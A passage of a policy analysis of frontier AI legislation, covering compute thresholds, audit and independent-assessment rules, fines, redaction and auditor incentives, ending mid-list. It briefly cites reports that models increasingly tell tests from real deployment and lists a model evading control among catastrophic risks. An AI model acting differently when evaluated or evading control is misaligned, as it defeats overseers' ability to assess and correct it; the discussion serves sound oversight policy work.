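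The Under Secretary may raise any of these figures but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review them, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Because an increase only removes duties, this delay postpones relief for companies rather than giving them time to prepare for new duties.

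The bill's criteria for updating the thresholds do not fit the Under Secretary's power to change them well. The Under Secretary must choose the levels that best capture the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, and must account for advances in algorithmic efficiency. But more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the Under Secretary cannot do.

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it takes 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ operations. Under an older rule of thumb, the requirement halves every eight months, so after two years it has halved three times, to 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. A new model with the same capability would fall outside the law, and the Under Secretary could do nothing about it.

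Most newer estimates have the requirement falling faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
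| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 50 times (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² |

At the best-guess rate, reaching the same capability takes a hundredth of the original compute after two years. The rate is very uncertain, because developers rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks go out of date quickly. The estimates that Epoch AI collected run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60-fold from a weighted average of its data, or 16-fold from the median. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) found in October that sources still disagreed by an order of magnitude. The problem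 with a raise-only rule does not depend on the exact rate, because even at twofold a year, the model in the example is well below the threshold after two years.

GPT-5, OpenAI's best model when it was released in August 2025, may have been below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in both California's law and the federal bill. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, although it probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, but labels that estimate low-precision.

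The example has limits. Epoch AI expected the next generation of GPT models to use more compute again, so the most capable models may well stay above the threshold. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also found that progress at the frontier came mainly from larger training runs. The big efficiency gains were below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by factors of up to 8,000 over the period studied. A raise-only rule would therefore mostly miss developers who reproduce a capability some time after the leaders. By then companies and governments may have had a year or two to prepare defences, which helps more with software flaws, which they can patch, than with biological weapons.

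It's also unclear whether the Under Secretary could undo an increase. Agencies can normally repeal their own rules, and repealing an increase would restore the figure in the statute. But that would lower the threshold, and a company could argue that the act allows only increases. On that reading, a mistaken increase to 10²⁷ would last until Congress passed a new law.

### How many models each figure covers

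The European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this procedure as a way to revise thresholds quickly.

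The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism, though the act already lets a provider argue that its model is an exception. Nine months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update. Tens of models were about to pass the threshold, and the rules became enforceable that August. An agency may hesitate to move a threshold while companies are preparing to comply with it.

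The Commission's threshold for fine-tuning is neater because it scales with the original model. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations was also close to a third of its main threshold, but it was a fixed number that the agency would have had to keep revising as models grew.

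Epoch AI's list, which ends around mid-2025, contains 33 models at or above 10²⁵ operations and notes 22 more that might qualify. Only two have numerical estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI had to infer the compute for some models from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator that could demand developers' own records would have more accurate figures.

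The numbers have probably grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030 (61 to 528). GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

These forecasts are the best argument for raising thresholds. An office that can examine ten models closely cannot do the same for 200, most of which will be far behind the frontier. The argument is weaker for a law with size tiers, because a few companies train many of the models, and each company can use one safety framework for all its models.

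A law could instead tie its threshold to the largest training run so far. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, about 11 new models in 2030 would be within a factor of ten of the largest run, which is a manageable number. But the *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the compute used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold tied to them would rise just as fast. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would no longer be covered within a year or two, only because other developers had trained bigger models.

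### Compute, spending, capability or size

Training compute is easy to estimate in advance but is only a rough guide to danger. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. If the least efficient developer needed 10²⁶ operations, the most efficient would need about 1.6 × 10²⁴. Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it runs, which developers can increase to get better answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to it.

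Developers can also get around a compute threshold, most obviously through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The FRONTIER Act counts compute used for later modifications of a model but does not clearly count the compute used to train a separate teacher. A large developer's distilled model could therefore fall outside the developer's safety framework, which only has to cover frontier models.

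Developers could also report false compute figures. No regime has an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). SB 1047 would have given the state a second source of information by requiring operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

A threshold based on spending on a single training run has most of the weaknesses of a compute threshold, and it goes out of date faster because the price of computing also falls. Total spending on AI is a better measure of a developer's ambitions. The FRONTIER Act counts money whether a company records it as an expense or as an investment, so a company can't lower its total by switching between the two. Companies could still dispute how to count shared costs, such as those of a data centre that trains models at night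 and serves customers by day.

The law is meant to regulate systems by what they can do, so a perfect capability test would be the most accurate trigger. Warner's U.S. Senate bill uses a capability trigger, which applies to systems that combine several models as well as to single models. Such a trigger could cover the kind of small, specialised model that worried Governor Newsom. However, nobody can test a model before it exists, and a poor result may only mean that the testers did not know how to bring out the capability. *Toward a Global Regime* adds that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones.

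Warner's bill also sets a fine of at least $100,000 a day for a provider that wrongly decides its model is not dangerous enough to be covered, releases it without first giving the NSA access, and does not fix the problem within seven days of a notice. The provider can contest the need to register a model, but the board has no deadline for finishing the tests that would settle the dispute. Because the definition includes any model that someone "could" modify to be dangerous, cautious companies would probably register almost everything, while others would test as little as possible.

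Revenue is the easiest trigger to check, since companies already have accountants and auditors for it. It also indicates who can afford to comply, which is sensible for a law to consider. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the group Newsom convened after his veto, argues that duties should match the risk and leave organisations with the resources to meet them. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending test, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on AI and sold nothing would avoid the heavier duties. It might keep powerful models for its own use, where outsiders would find them hardest to observe. Requiring either high revenue or high spending would close this gap, though the revenue threshold would then have to be much higher than $50 million to spare small firms.

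No single trigger is accurate, easy to measure and hard to evade, so it makes sense to use each for a different purpose. *Beyond Training* accepts compute as a first screen to find models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests could then determine which of those models need the strictest treatment, and company size could determine how much paperwork the developer must file. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests several thresholds, any one of which would be enough, so that a narrow biology model could qualify on its biological abilities alone. Test results could also help the agency set its compute threshold. If models at 3 × 10²⁵ operations began to pass tests that only models at 10²⁶ had passed the year before, the agency would have direct evidence for lowering it.

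### How much the agency should be free to decide

Uncertainty about efficiency is the strongest reason to give the agency wide discretion. A legislature that wrote automatic cuts into the statute would have to guess whether to cut the threshold by half or by nine-tenths each year. Progress might also speed up suddenly. Tadepalli simulated AI systems helping with AI research, and 49% of the simulations produced a self-sustaining acceleration. The timing of reviews also matters, because if the agency reviewed thresholds only every two years and each change took another 180 days to apply, a figure could be two and a half years old before the agency replaced it. At tenfold progress a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of more than 300 in that period.

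Opponents of agency discretion worry that an agency will keep expanding its reach. Developers plan large training runs long in advance, and investors want to know which rules will apply when the model is ready. An agency free to lower thresholds could bring in universities and start-ups that no legislator meant to regulate. Raise-only rules and fixed cost floors prevent this and leave elected legislators to decide how far the law can reach.

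A raise-only rule keeps an overzealous agency from lowering thresholds to cover more companies, but the public would still be at risk if industry captured the agency. An Under Secretary under industry pressure could raise the compute threshold to 10²⁸ and exempt nearly every existing model, limited only by the act's criteria and how a court interpreted them.

A range set in the statute would address both dangers. Congress could, for example, let the agency set the compute threshold anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations and require it to publish the test results behind each change. The size tiers would still protect small firms if the threshold fell. The dollar amounts could rise automatically with inflation, as SB 1047's would have, which would remove the most routine reason to raise them by regulation.

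Even a freely adjustable compute threshold will work only for a limited time. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulating by compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could one day train a catastrophically dangerous model. Well before then, the agency would have trouble lowering the threshold without covering thousands of harmless models. In the EU, the Commission can designate an individual model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. An American agency with that power could regulate one unusually dangerous small model without covering others of the same size. The July FRONTIER Act would not allow this, because no model below its compute threshold can count as a frontier model, however capable.

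## What binding audit rules require

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework (a compliance audit) or judge whether that framework is good enough (an adequacy assessment). If a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, a compliance auditor would check whether staff ran those tests on the right model before release. An auditor assessing adequacy would judge whether the tests would have caught a dangerous model and whether the developer's safeguards would have worked. A developer that promises very little can easily pass a compliance audit, while a more ambitious one may fail.

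The July FRONTIER Act treats compliance and adequacy separately. The House of Representatives text requires large developers to have a yearly audit that checks compliance. Very large developers must also retain an IVO, which assesses adequacy. The IVO decides how often to report based on how severe the risks are and how fast they change, but it must report at least every six months. It assesses the framework, governance, risk monitoring and the handling of detected risks, including risks from models that the developer uses only internally.

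SB 1047's single yearly audit would have combined checking compliance with judging the adequacy of a developer's safety protocol. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's main safety section, which required developers to take reasonable care and to write a safety protocol that would satisfy this duty if carried out. An auditor could hardly have certified compliance without judging whether the protocol was adequate.

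The California Legislature made compliance easier to audit by making developers state their protocol's requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell whether they had followed them. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent clause, so a developer could write "we test for serious risks where appropriate" and leave its auditor with almost nothing to check. The Under Secretary could fix this in the rules on what frameworks must contain.

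### What the rules have to settle

SB 1047 covered some of the issues that any audit regime raises, and the agency would have had to settle the others by regulation.

| Question | What SB 1047 fixed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Compliance with the main safety section | The period covered and how deeply to examine each duty |
| Access | Unredacted materials "as necessary" | Whether auditors could interview staff and test models |
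| Methods | "Best practices for auditors" | Sampling, testing and standards of evidence |
| Report contents | Steps taken to comply, violations, recommendations and internal controls | How to grade violations, and any further contents |
| Signature | The lead auditor certifies the results | How certain the auditor must be |
| Retention | The developer keeps the full report while the model is available, plus five years | Whether the auditor keeps its working papers |
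| Publication | The developer publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the Attorney General | The deadline |
| Redaction | Allowed only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information | Who reviews a disputed redaction |

The agency could have filled some of these gaps by writing binding requirements "applicable to audits". That power clearly covered how auditors work, but it's less clear that it allowed new duties on developers, such as meeting a publication deadline or making engineers available for interviews.

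The regulations also had to be consistent with federal guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). That would have saved developers from contradictory standards but tied California's audit rules to an office the state doesn't control. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) refers to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a third name for CAISI, and reports that the White House recently asked some of the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

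The FRONTIER Act is more generous on access. It gives both kinds of auditor timely access to the materials, records, personnel and systems their work reasonably requires. But in a compliance audit, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These restrictions make sense for model weights or instructions for getting past a safeguard, but if developers applied them to everything, it would be hard for anyone to check the auditor's work later. Auditors of American public companies must keep enough documentation for an experienced outsider to understand what they did and why. The FRONTIER Act requires the developer to keep the compliance report but doesn't require the auditor to keep anything.

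The rules for IVOs are tighter. The developer's security measures must be "narrowly tailored", the IVO must describe in its report any material limit on its access, and both must keep the report and supporting materials for at least five years. There is no obvious reason not to apply the same terms to compliance audits.

The weakest part of the federal compliance audit is its method. The bill orders the Under Secretary to write minimum requirements for IVO assessments but not for compliance audits, which need only follow "generally accepted" auditing approaches. Few such approaches exist for frontier AI. Two auditors could therefore examine the same developer, interpret "substantially complied" differently, and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule.

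### Audits that start before their rules

SB 1047 required developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2026, but it gave the agency until 1 January 2027 to issue the audit regulations. Auditors would therefore have worked for a year without detailed rules, or longer if the board had delayed its approval. Because the bill set no date for finishing the audit report, a cautious developer might have hired its first auditor in late December 2026 and waited for the rules.

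The clause telling auditors to follow the agency's regulations also mistakenly cites the subdivision on compute thresholds instead of the one on audits. A court would probably have corrected this, because the audit subdivision describes its rules as binding, but an auditor facing a fine would certainly have raised it.

The federal bill puts the steps for adequacy assessments in a better order, but it allows delay. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the IVO rules. Very large developers must then hire an IVO within a year of the first licence to an IVO with capacity to take on work. If the act had become law on 1 March 2027 and the Under Secretary had issued that first licence on 1 December, developers could have waited until 1 December 2028 to hire an IVO. With six months allowed for each report, the first one might not have arrived until June 2029. Since the bill sets no deadline for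 the first licence, a slow or unwilling Under Secretary could postpone the whole scheme.

Compliance audits would begin earlier. A developer that already counts as large must publish its framework and hire its compliance auditor within a year of enactment. The first auditor might therefore have almost no record of compliance to examine, unless the developer published early or the auditor waited some months before beginning.

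### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose an IVO finds that a very large developer monitors customers' use of its best model but barely monitors its own staff's use. The IVO recommends extending the monitoring and files its report on 1 March.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March (day 0) | The IVO sends its full report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| 15 March (day 14) | The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendation |
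| 22 March (day 21) | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate |
| 31 March (day 30) | The developer sends the government a post-assessment report, which includes the opinion |
| 31 March (day 30) | The developer publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the IVO's report |

The simultaneous delivery on day 0 is valuable because the developer can't persuade the IVO to soften its final report before the government sees it, although it could still lobby the IVO over earlier drafts. The IVO's later opinion lacks this protection because it reaches the government through the developer. Hiding a bad opinion would be risky, since the bill penalises material omissions from the post-assessment report, but having the IVO send both documents would be simpler.

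The public learns less than the government. It can read about the monitoring gap by 31 March, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the developer's response or the IVO's opinion of it, so readers may not learn whether the developer fixed the problem.

An IVO must also file a supplemental report out of cycle if new information leads it to decide that an earlier finding of acceptable risk no longer holds, that its recommendations would no longer be enough, or that the developer's account of its response has become inaccurate. The report is due within seven days of that decision. If the IVO in the example decided on 10 June that the model's new abilities had made the agreed monitoring inadequate, it would have to report by 17 June. The developer would reply by 24 June, the IVO would give its opinion by 1 July, and the Under Secretary would receive both by 8 July. The IVO must refer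 an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

The publication rule covers only regular reports, so the developer would not have to publish the supplemental report, which would go to the government and to any state attorneys general who had opted in. The next regular report would be due by 1 September and its public version by 1 October. The developer's website could therefore display a favourable assessment for more than three months after its auditor had withdrawn it. A one-line public notice of withdrawal would solve this without revealing anything sensitive.

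The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, check whether a developer has made recommended changes, or investigate a serious incident. These assessments are the government's best way to follow up on a developer's promises, because the developer's day-14 letter may describe only the action it "intends to take".

### When the developer refuses to change anything

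Section 5 of the July bill requires a developer to answer the IVO's recommendations but not to adopt them. The failures it lists as grounds for a fine include not hiring an IVO, withholding records, not replying and not publishing, but not running an inadequate safety programme. Section 4 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, and breaking that duty carries a fine. A developer could therefore avoid a fine by writing a weak framework and following it.

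This gives a developer some reason to promise less. It may also rewrite its framework after a bad compliance audit, since a material change requires only a published justification within 30 days. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements would limit how far a developer could weaken its framework. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's July summary, frameworks must conform to these requirements, although the bill's section on developers' duties doesn't mention them.

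The rulemaking section may let the Under Secretary make some recommendations compulsory. It requires the Under Secretary to write provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", and "corrective action" could mean changes by the developer. But the phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs, so it may mean only that a faulty IVO must correct its own methods. Even if it covers developers, the list of fines in section 5 doesn't include breaking such a rule, so a developer would have a decent argument that nobody could penalise it.

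That leaves the government with few options between receiving an unsatisfactory letter and suspending a model. The emergency power requires a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a missing safeguard will often be serious but less urgent than that. In the monitoring example, the Under Secretary could order another assessment, but it would probably show the same gap.

Trahan's November revision would add corrective orders, according to Targeted News Service. Such an order would require the developer to fix a particular deficiency, and refusing would itself be a violation. The strength of this power will depend on the final text. An order needs a deadline, a standard of proof and a route of appeal, and the bill should specify whether an appeal suspends the order. If a developer can keep running the model unchanged during a year of litigation, the order won't help much, because the technology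 changes every few months.

When an IVO's recommendations can become legal orders, the IVO has to be more careful about what it recommends, and developers will fight harder over the wording of its reports. The government should therefore decide for itself whether a change is needed, using the IVO's report as evidence, so that a private firm is not in effect regulating its client.

#### What a fine is worth

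The July bill sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation and counts each day separately, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, and the fine would be at most 0.6% of that. For a developer at the $5 billion threshold, revenue averages about $139 million a month, so $30 million is roughly a fifth of one month's revenue. A company might accept that fine to keep a release on schedule.

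The fine matters much less to a bigger company. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $30 million in a little over five hours. A violation lasting a full year would cost it $365 million, or 0.7% of its yearly revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For the same company, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The American fine would take more than four years to reach that amount.

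The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction, and defying a court is much riskier than paying a daily fine. An injunction can only enforce existing duties, though, so without corrective orders it could force a developer to answer its auditor but not to follow the auditor's advice.

SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. A $1 billion training run could have led to a $100 million fine for a first violation. These fines applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that simply refused to hire an auditor would have faced an injunction but probably no fine.

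### Redaction and METR's assessment of Anthropic

A developer can redact much of the useful evidence from a voluntary assessment. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published one such assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

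Both bills would probably have allowed this. Neither lets a company redact information just because it would help competitors, but information that is valuable because competitors lack it is usually a trade secret. Anthropic could also have argued that faster progress elsewhere would endanger public safety. The FRONTIER Act limits redactions of an IVO's report to what is "reasonably necessary". That might have made Anthropic publish ranges or rounded figures where it could, but it would not have had to publish the underlying data.

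The larger difference is who sees the full report. An IVO's unredacted report goes straight to the Under Secretary, so the government could examine the evidence behind its conclusions. The House of Representatives text is muddled on compliance audits. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access only to a redacted report. Another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it has redacted. Read together, the clauses let the Under Secretary see everything but give the Attorney General, who has to bring the cases, only the redacted version. SB 1047 let California's Attorney General obtain the full report on request.

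Under the federal bill, the Attorney General and participating states can challenge a redaction in an IVO's report as too broad, and the Under Secretary then has 30 days to review it. Journalists, researchers and the IVO itself can't bring a challenge, and the bill exempts the report from freedom of information requests. An Under Secretary who wanted to avoid a dispute with a developer could let almost any redaction stand unless the Attorney General or a participating state challenged it, and even then the Under Secretary would decide.

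Readers of METR's assessment at least learned that the most informative evidence was missing. The FRONTIER Act would require the public version of a report to describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, but not its effect on the conclusions. The public version could therefore list "trade secrets relating to training" as redacted without disclosing that the main finding depends on them. The audit rules should require the auditor to sign a statement on how far the published evidence supports each conclusion and whether the redactions leave a misleading impression.

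The auditor should also approve the developer's summary, which most people will read instead of the report. The bill bans knowingly false statements in the reports that accompany new models and penalises misrepresentations to the Under Secretary, but neither provision clearly covers a flattering public summary of an audit. This concern seems realistic, because METR concluded in a separate review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up.

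The case is an imperfect test, because METR was not auditing Anthropic against a safety framework. It also exposes a possible gap in the scope of the FRONTIER Act, which defines catastrophic risk by its outcomes, including harm from weapons, from unsupervised crimes and from a model evading control. Faster AI research isn't one of them, even though it can leave a developer less time to prepare for all three. An IVO could examine it as part of risk monitoring, but a developer might object that it is outside the IVO's remit. The Under Secretary could settle the question by naming faster AI research in the minimum requirements for assessments.

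### What Illinois and the European Union ask of outsiders

Illinois legislators passed their frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the draft Great American AI Act appeared in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Illinois law provides for outside audits, which California dropped from SB 53. Trahan's July summary lists SB 315 among the closely related state laws targeted by the federal bill's ban on new state audit obligations. Because the November revision sets only minimum requirements, Illinois could keep its own audits and demand more than Congress does. A developer might then face two audits of the same framework, and it would make sense for each government to accept the other's report where the requirements match.

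The EU relies much less on outside auditors. Its AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but lets providers do this themselves. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. Signatories must assess at least once a year whether their own frameworks are adequate and how well they have followed them. The FRONTIER Act assigns both of these assessments to outsiders.

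The Code requires a signatory to have independent evaluators test its model unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the signatory has searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. The second exception is sensible while the field is small, but a company could use it to avoid outside testing by offering evaluators unattractive terms. The evaluators don't have to give an opinion on the company's governance or its framework.

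The EU compensates for this with stronger public powers. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. So the EU needs fewer private auditors, if the AI Office has enough staff to do the evaluations. An American agency that couldn't test models itself would depend far more on the quality of the IVOs' reports.

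### How far an auditor can judge adequacy

The FRONTIER Act measures adequacy by weighing a model's benefits against its risks. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that the anticipated benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, taking the probability and size of both into account. In the simplest form, the test is

*B* > *p* × *L*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* is the probability of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and *L* is the loss it would cause. If a model is worth $50 billion to society and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model passes whenever *p* is below 5%.

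Nobody can estimate *p* that precisely. An auditor who put it at 0.01% would calculate an expected loss of $100 million and approve the model easily. Another who put it at 10% would get $100 billion and reject it. Such catastrophes have no track record from which to calculate a rate, so both auditors would rely heavily on judgement. The bill also leaves open whose benefits count and how to compare money with lives.

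The formula has a second problem, which better science would not fix. Suppose *p* is 4% and a safeguard costing $1 billion would halve it. The safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $20 billion, yet the test doesn't require it, because the model already passes. A better standard would require the developer to adopt every available safeguard whose benefit clearly exceeds its cost. Auditors could also apply it more easily, since comparing two sets of safeguards is usually simpler than estimating the total risk.

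Auditors can already answer narrower questions fairly well. They can attack a safeguard and record how often it fails, check whether an alarm reaches someone with the authority to stop a model, or compare one developer's practices with another's. They can also show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues call this an argument from inability and contrast it with arguments that a capable model is sufficiently controlled or can be trusted. Inability is the easiest of these to demonstrate, since a model that fails at the simple steps of a dangerous task is unlikely to manage the whole. But the argument stops working as models improve, and auditors then have to judge controls and trustworthiness with much less mature methods.

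The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment. An auditor may therefore follow every step of an approved method and still certify a dangerous model.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a plan for the profession, grades audits by how much assurance they give. Its four levels run from a time-limited review to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The second level is its near-term goal for the leading developers, and it considers the upper levels beyond current methods. The FRONTIER Act sets a less realistic standard. The Under Secretary must find an IVO's plan "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of risk, which no applicant could honestly promise today. The regulations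 could instead have auditors give a separate conclusion on each type of catastrophic risk, with their degree of confidence and the evidence that would change their minds.

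## Licensing, paying and supervising the auditors

An auditor has a reason to write a mild report if the client chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. A harsh report can cost the auditor years of income, and there is usually no penalty for a mild one unless something goes badly wrong. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that Enron had to restate the following year.

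Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay both their yearly compliance auditor and their IVO. For compliance audits, the House of Representatives text bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the results. Those rules prevent a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. The bill contains no such bans for IVOs, whose judgements matter more, and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations.

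### A randomised test in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the work. Some audits sold for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors were presumably making numbers up. The scheme had these problems despite safeguards that looked strict. The regulator had to recertify each four-person audit team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

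Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants in two heavily polluted regions that had to use private audit firms. They randomly chose half the plants in each region for four changes and left the rest under the old system:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the scheme assigned at random.
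- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a re-check, but the visits were unannounced.
- From the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy, as measured by the re-checks.

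Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's reading met the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The four changes cut false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points, to about 6% of audits. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants at the same time reported more truthfully under the new terms, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting better auditors.

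Plants in the new scheme also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audit visit, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Because all four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

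### From 473 plants to about five developers

Gujarat's old system certified auditors, threatened them with decertification and limited their repeat business, but they still filed false reports on a large scale. The FRONTIER Act's plan for IVOs resembles that system more than the reformed one.

| | Gujarat before | Gujarat experiment | IVOs in the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
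| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Fee | Negotiated, often below cost | Flat, above cost | Negotiated |
| Re-checks | Almost none | A random 20% of readings | When the Under Secretary orders one |
| Pay for accuracy | No | In the second year | No |

Central payment would be the easiest change to copy. Developers could pay a levy to the agency, which would pay each IVO a fixed fee. If an assessment cost $10 million a year, that would be about 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer just over the $5 billion threshold. A fixed fee would also protect developers when only one IVO has spare capacity and could otherwise charge almost anything.

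Random assignment works less well in a small market. With five developers and three IVOs, an auditor would probably audit the same company again within a year or two. A random draw might also send cybersecurity specialists to a developer whose main risk is biological, and each new auditor would need months to learn the company's systems. The agency could instead match auditors to developers by expertise, for a fixed term of perhaps three years. Neither side could shorten or extend the term, so the developer could no longer dismiss a strict auditor.

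Re-checking a safety programme is harder than re-checking a chimney, where two competent teams should get similar measurements. Two competent IVOs may honestly disagree about whether a programme is adequate, but another team can still check many of the facts in an assessment, such as how often a safeguard fails against a particular attack. The bill doesn't require a different IVO to carry out a repeat assessment ordered by the Under Secretary, so an IVO could end up confirming its own work.

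A small market does make it possible to re-check more. Five developers with two reports a year each would produce only ten reports, so the agency could re-check part of every one. Suppose a mild report lets an IVO keep a contract worth $20 million in future profit, and losing its licence would cost it $50 million. A dishonest report pays if

*G* > *q* × *V*

where *G* is the gain from keeping the client, *q* is the chance of exposure and *V* is the value of the licence. If the agency re-checks one report in five, and a re-check exposes a bad report half the time, *q* is 10% and the expected loss is only $5 million. If the agency re-checks every report, *q* is 50%, the expected loss is $25 million, and honesty pays. Assigning auditors for fixed terms would remove most of the $20 million gain as well.

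Rep. Lori Trahan has proposed letting the government assign evaluators to developers. The July bill probably doesn't let the Under Secretary do this, since it tells the developer to "retain" an IVO, and Trahan's own summary calls the rulemaking authority "narrow". But if assignment were optional, developers would still choose their auditors most of the time, and an agency close to the industry could assign a friendly evaluator. The statute should make assignment the normal practice, with published reasons for each choice and payment from a central fund.

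Honest reports would also need to be backed by penalties. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because they faced penalties, but the July bill has no fine for running an inadequate safety programme.

### Getting and keeping a licence

An applicant for an IVO licence would have to give the Under Secretary a plan covering:

- the benchmarks, technologies and methods it would use to assess a developer;
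- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had carried it out;
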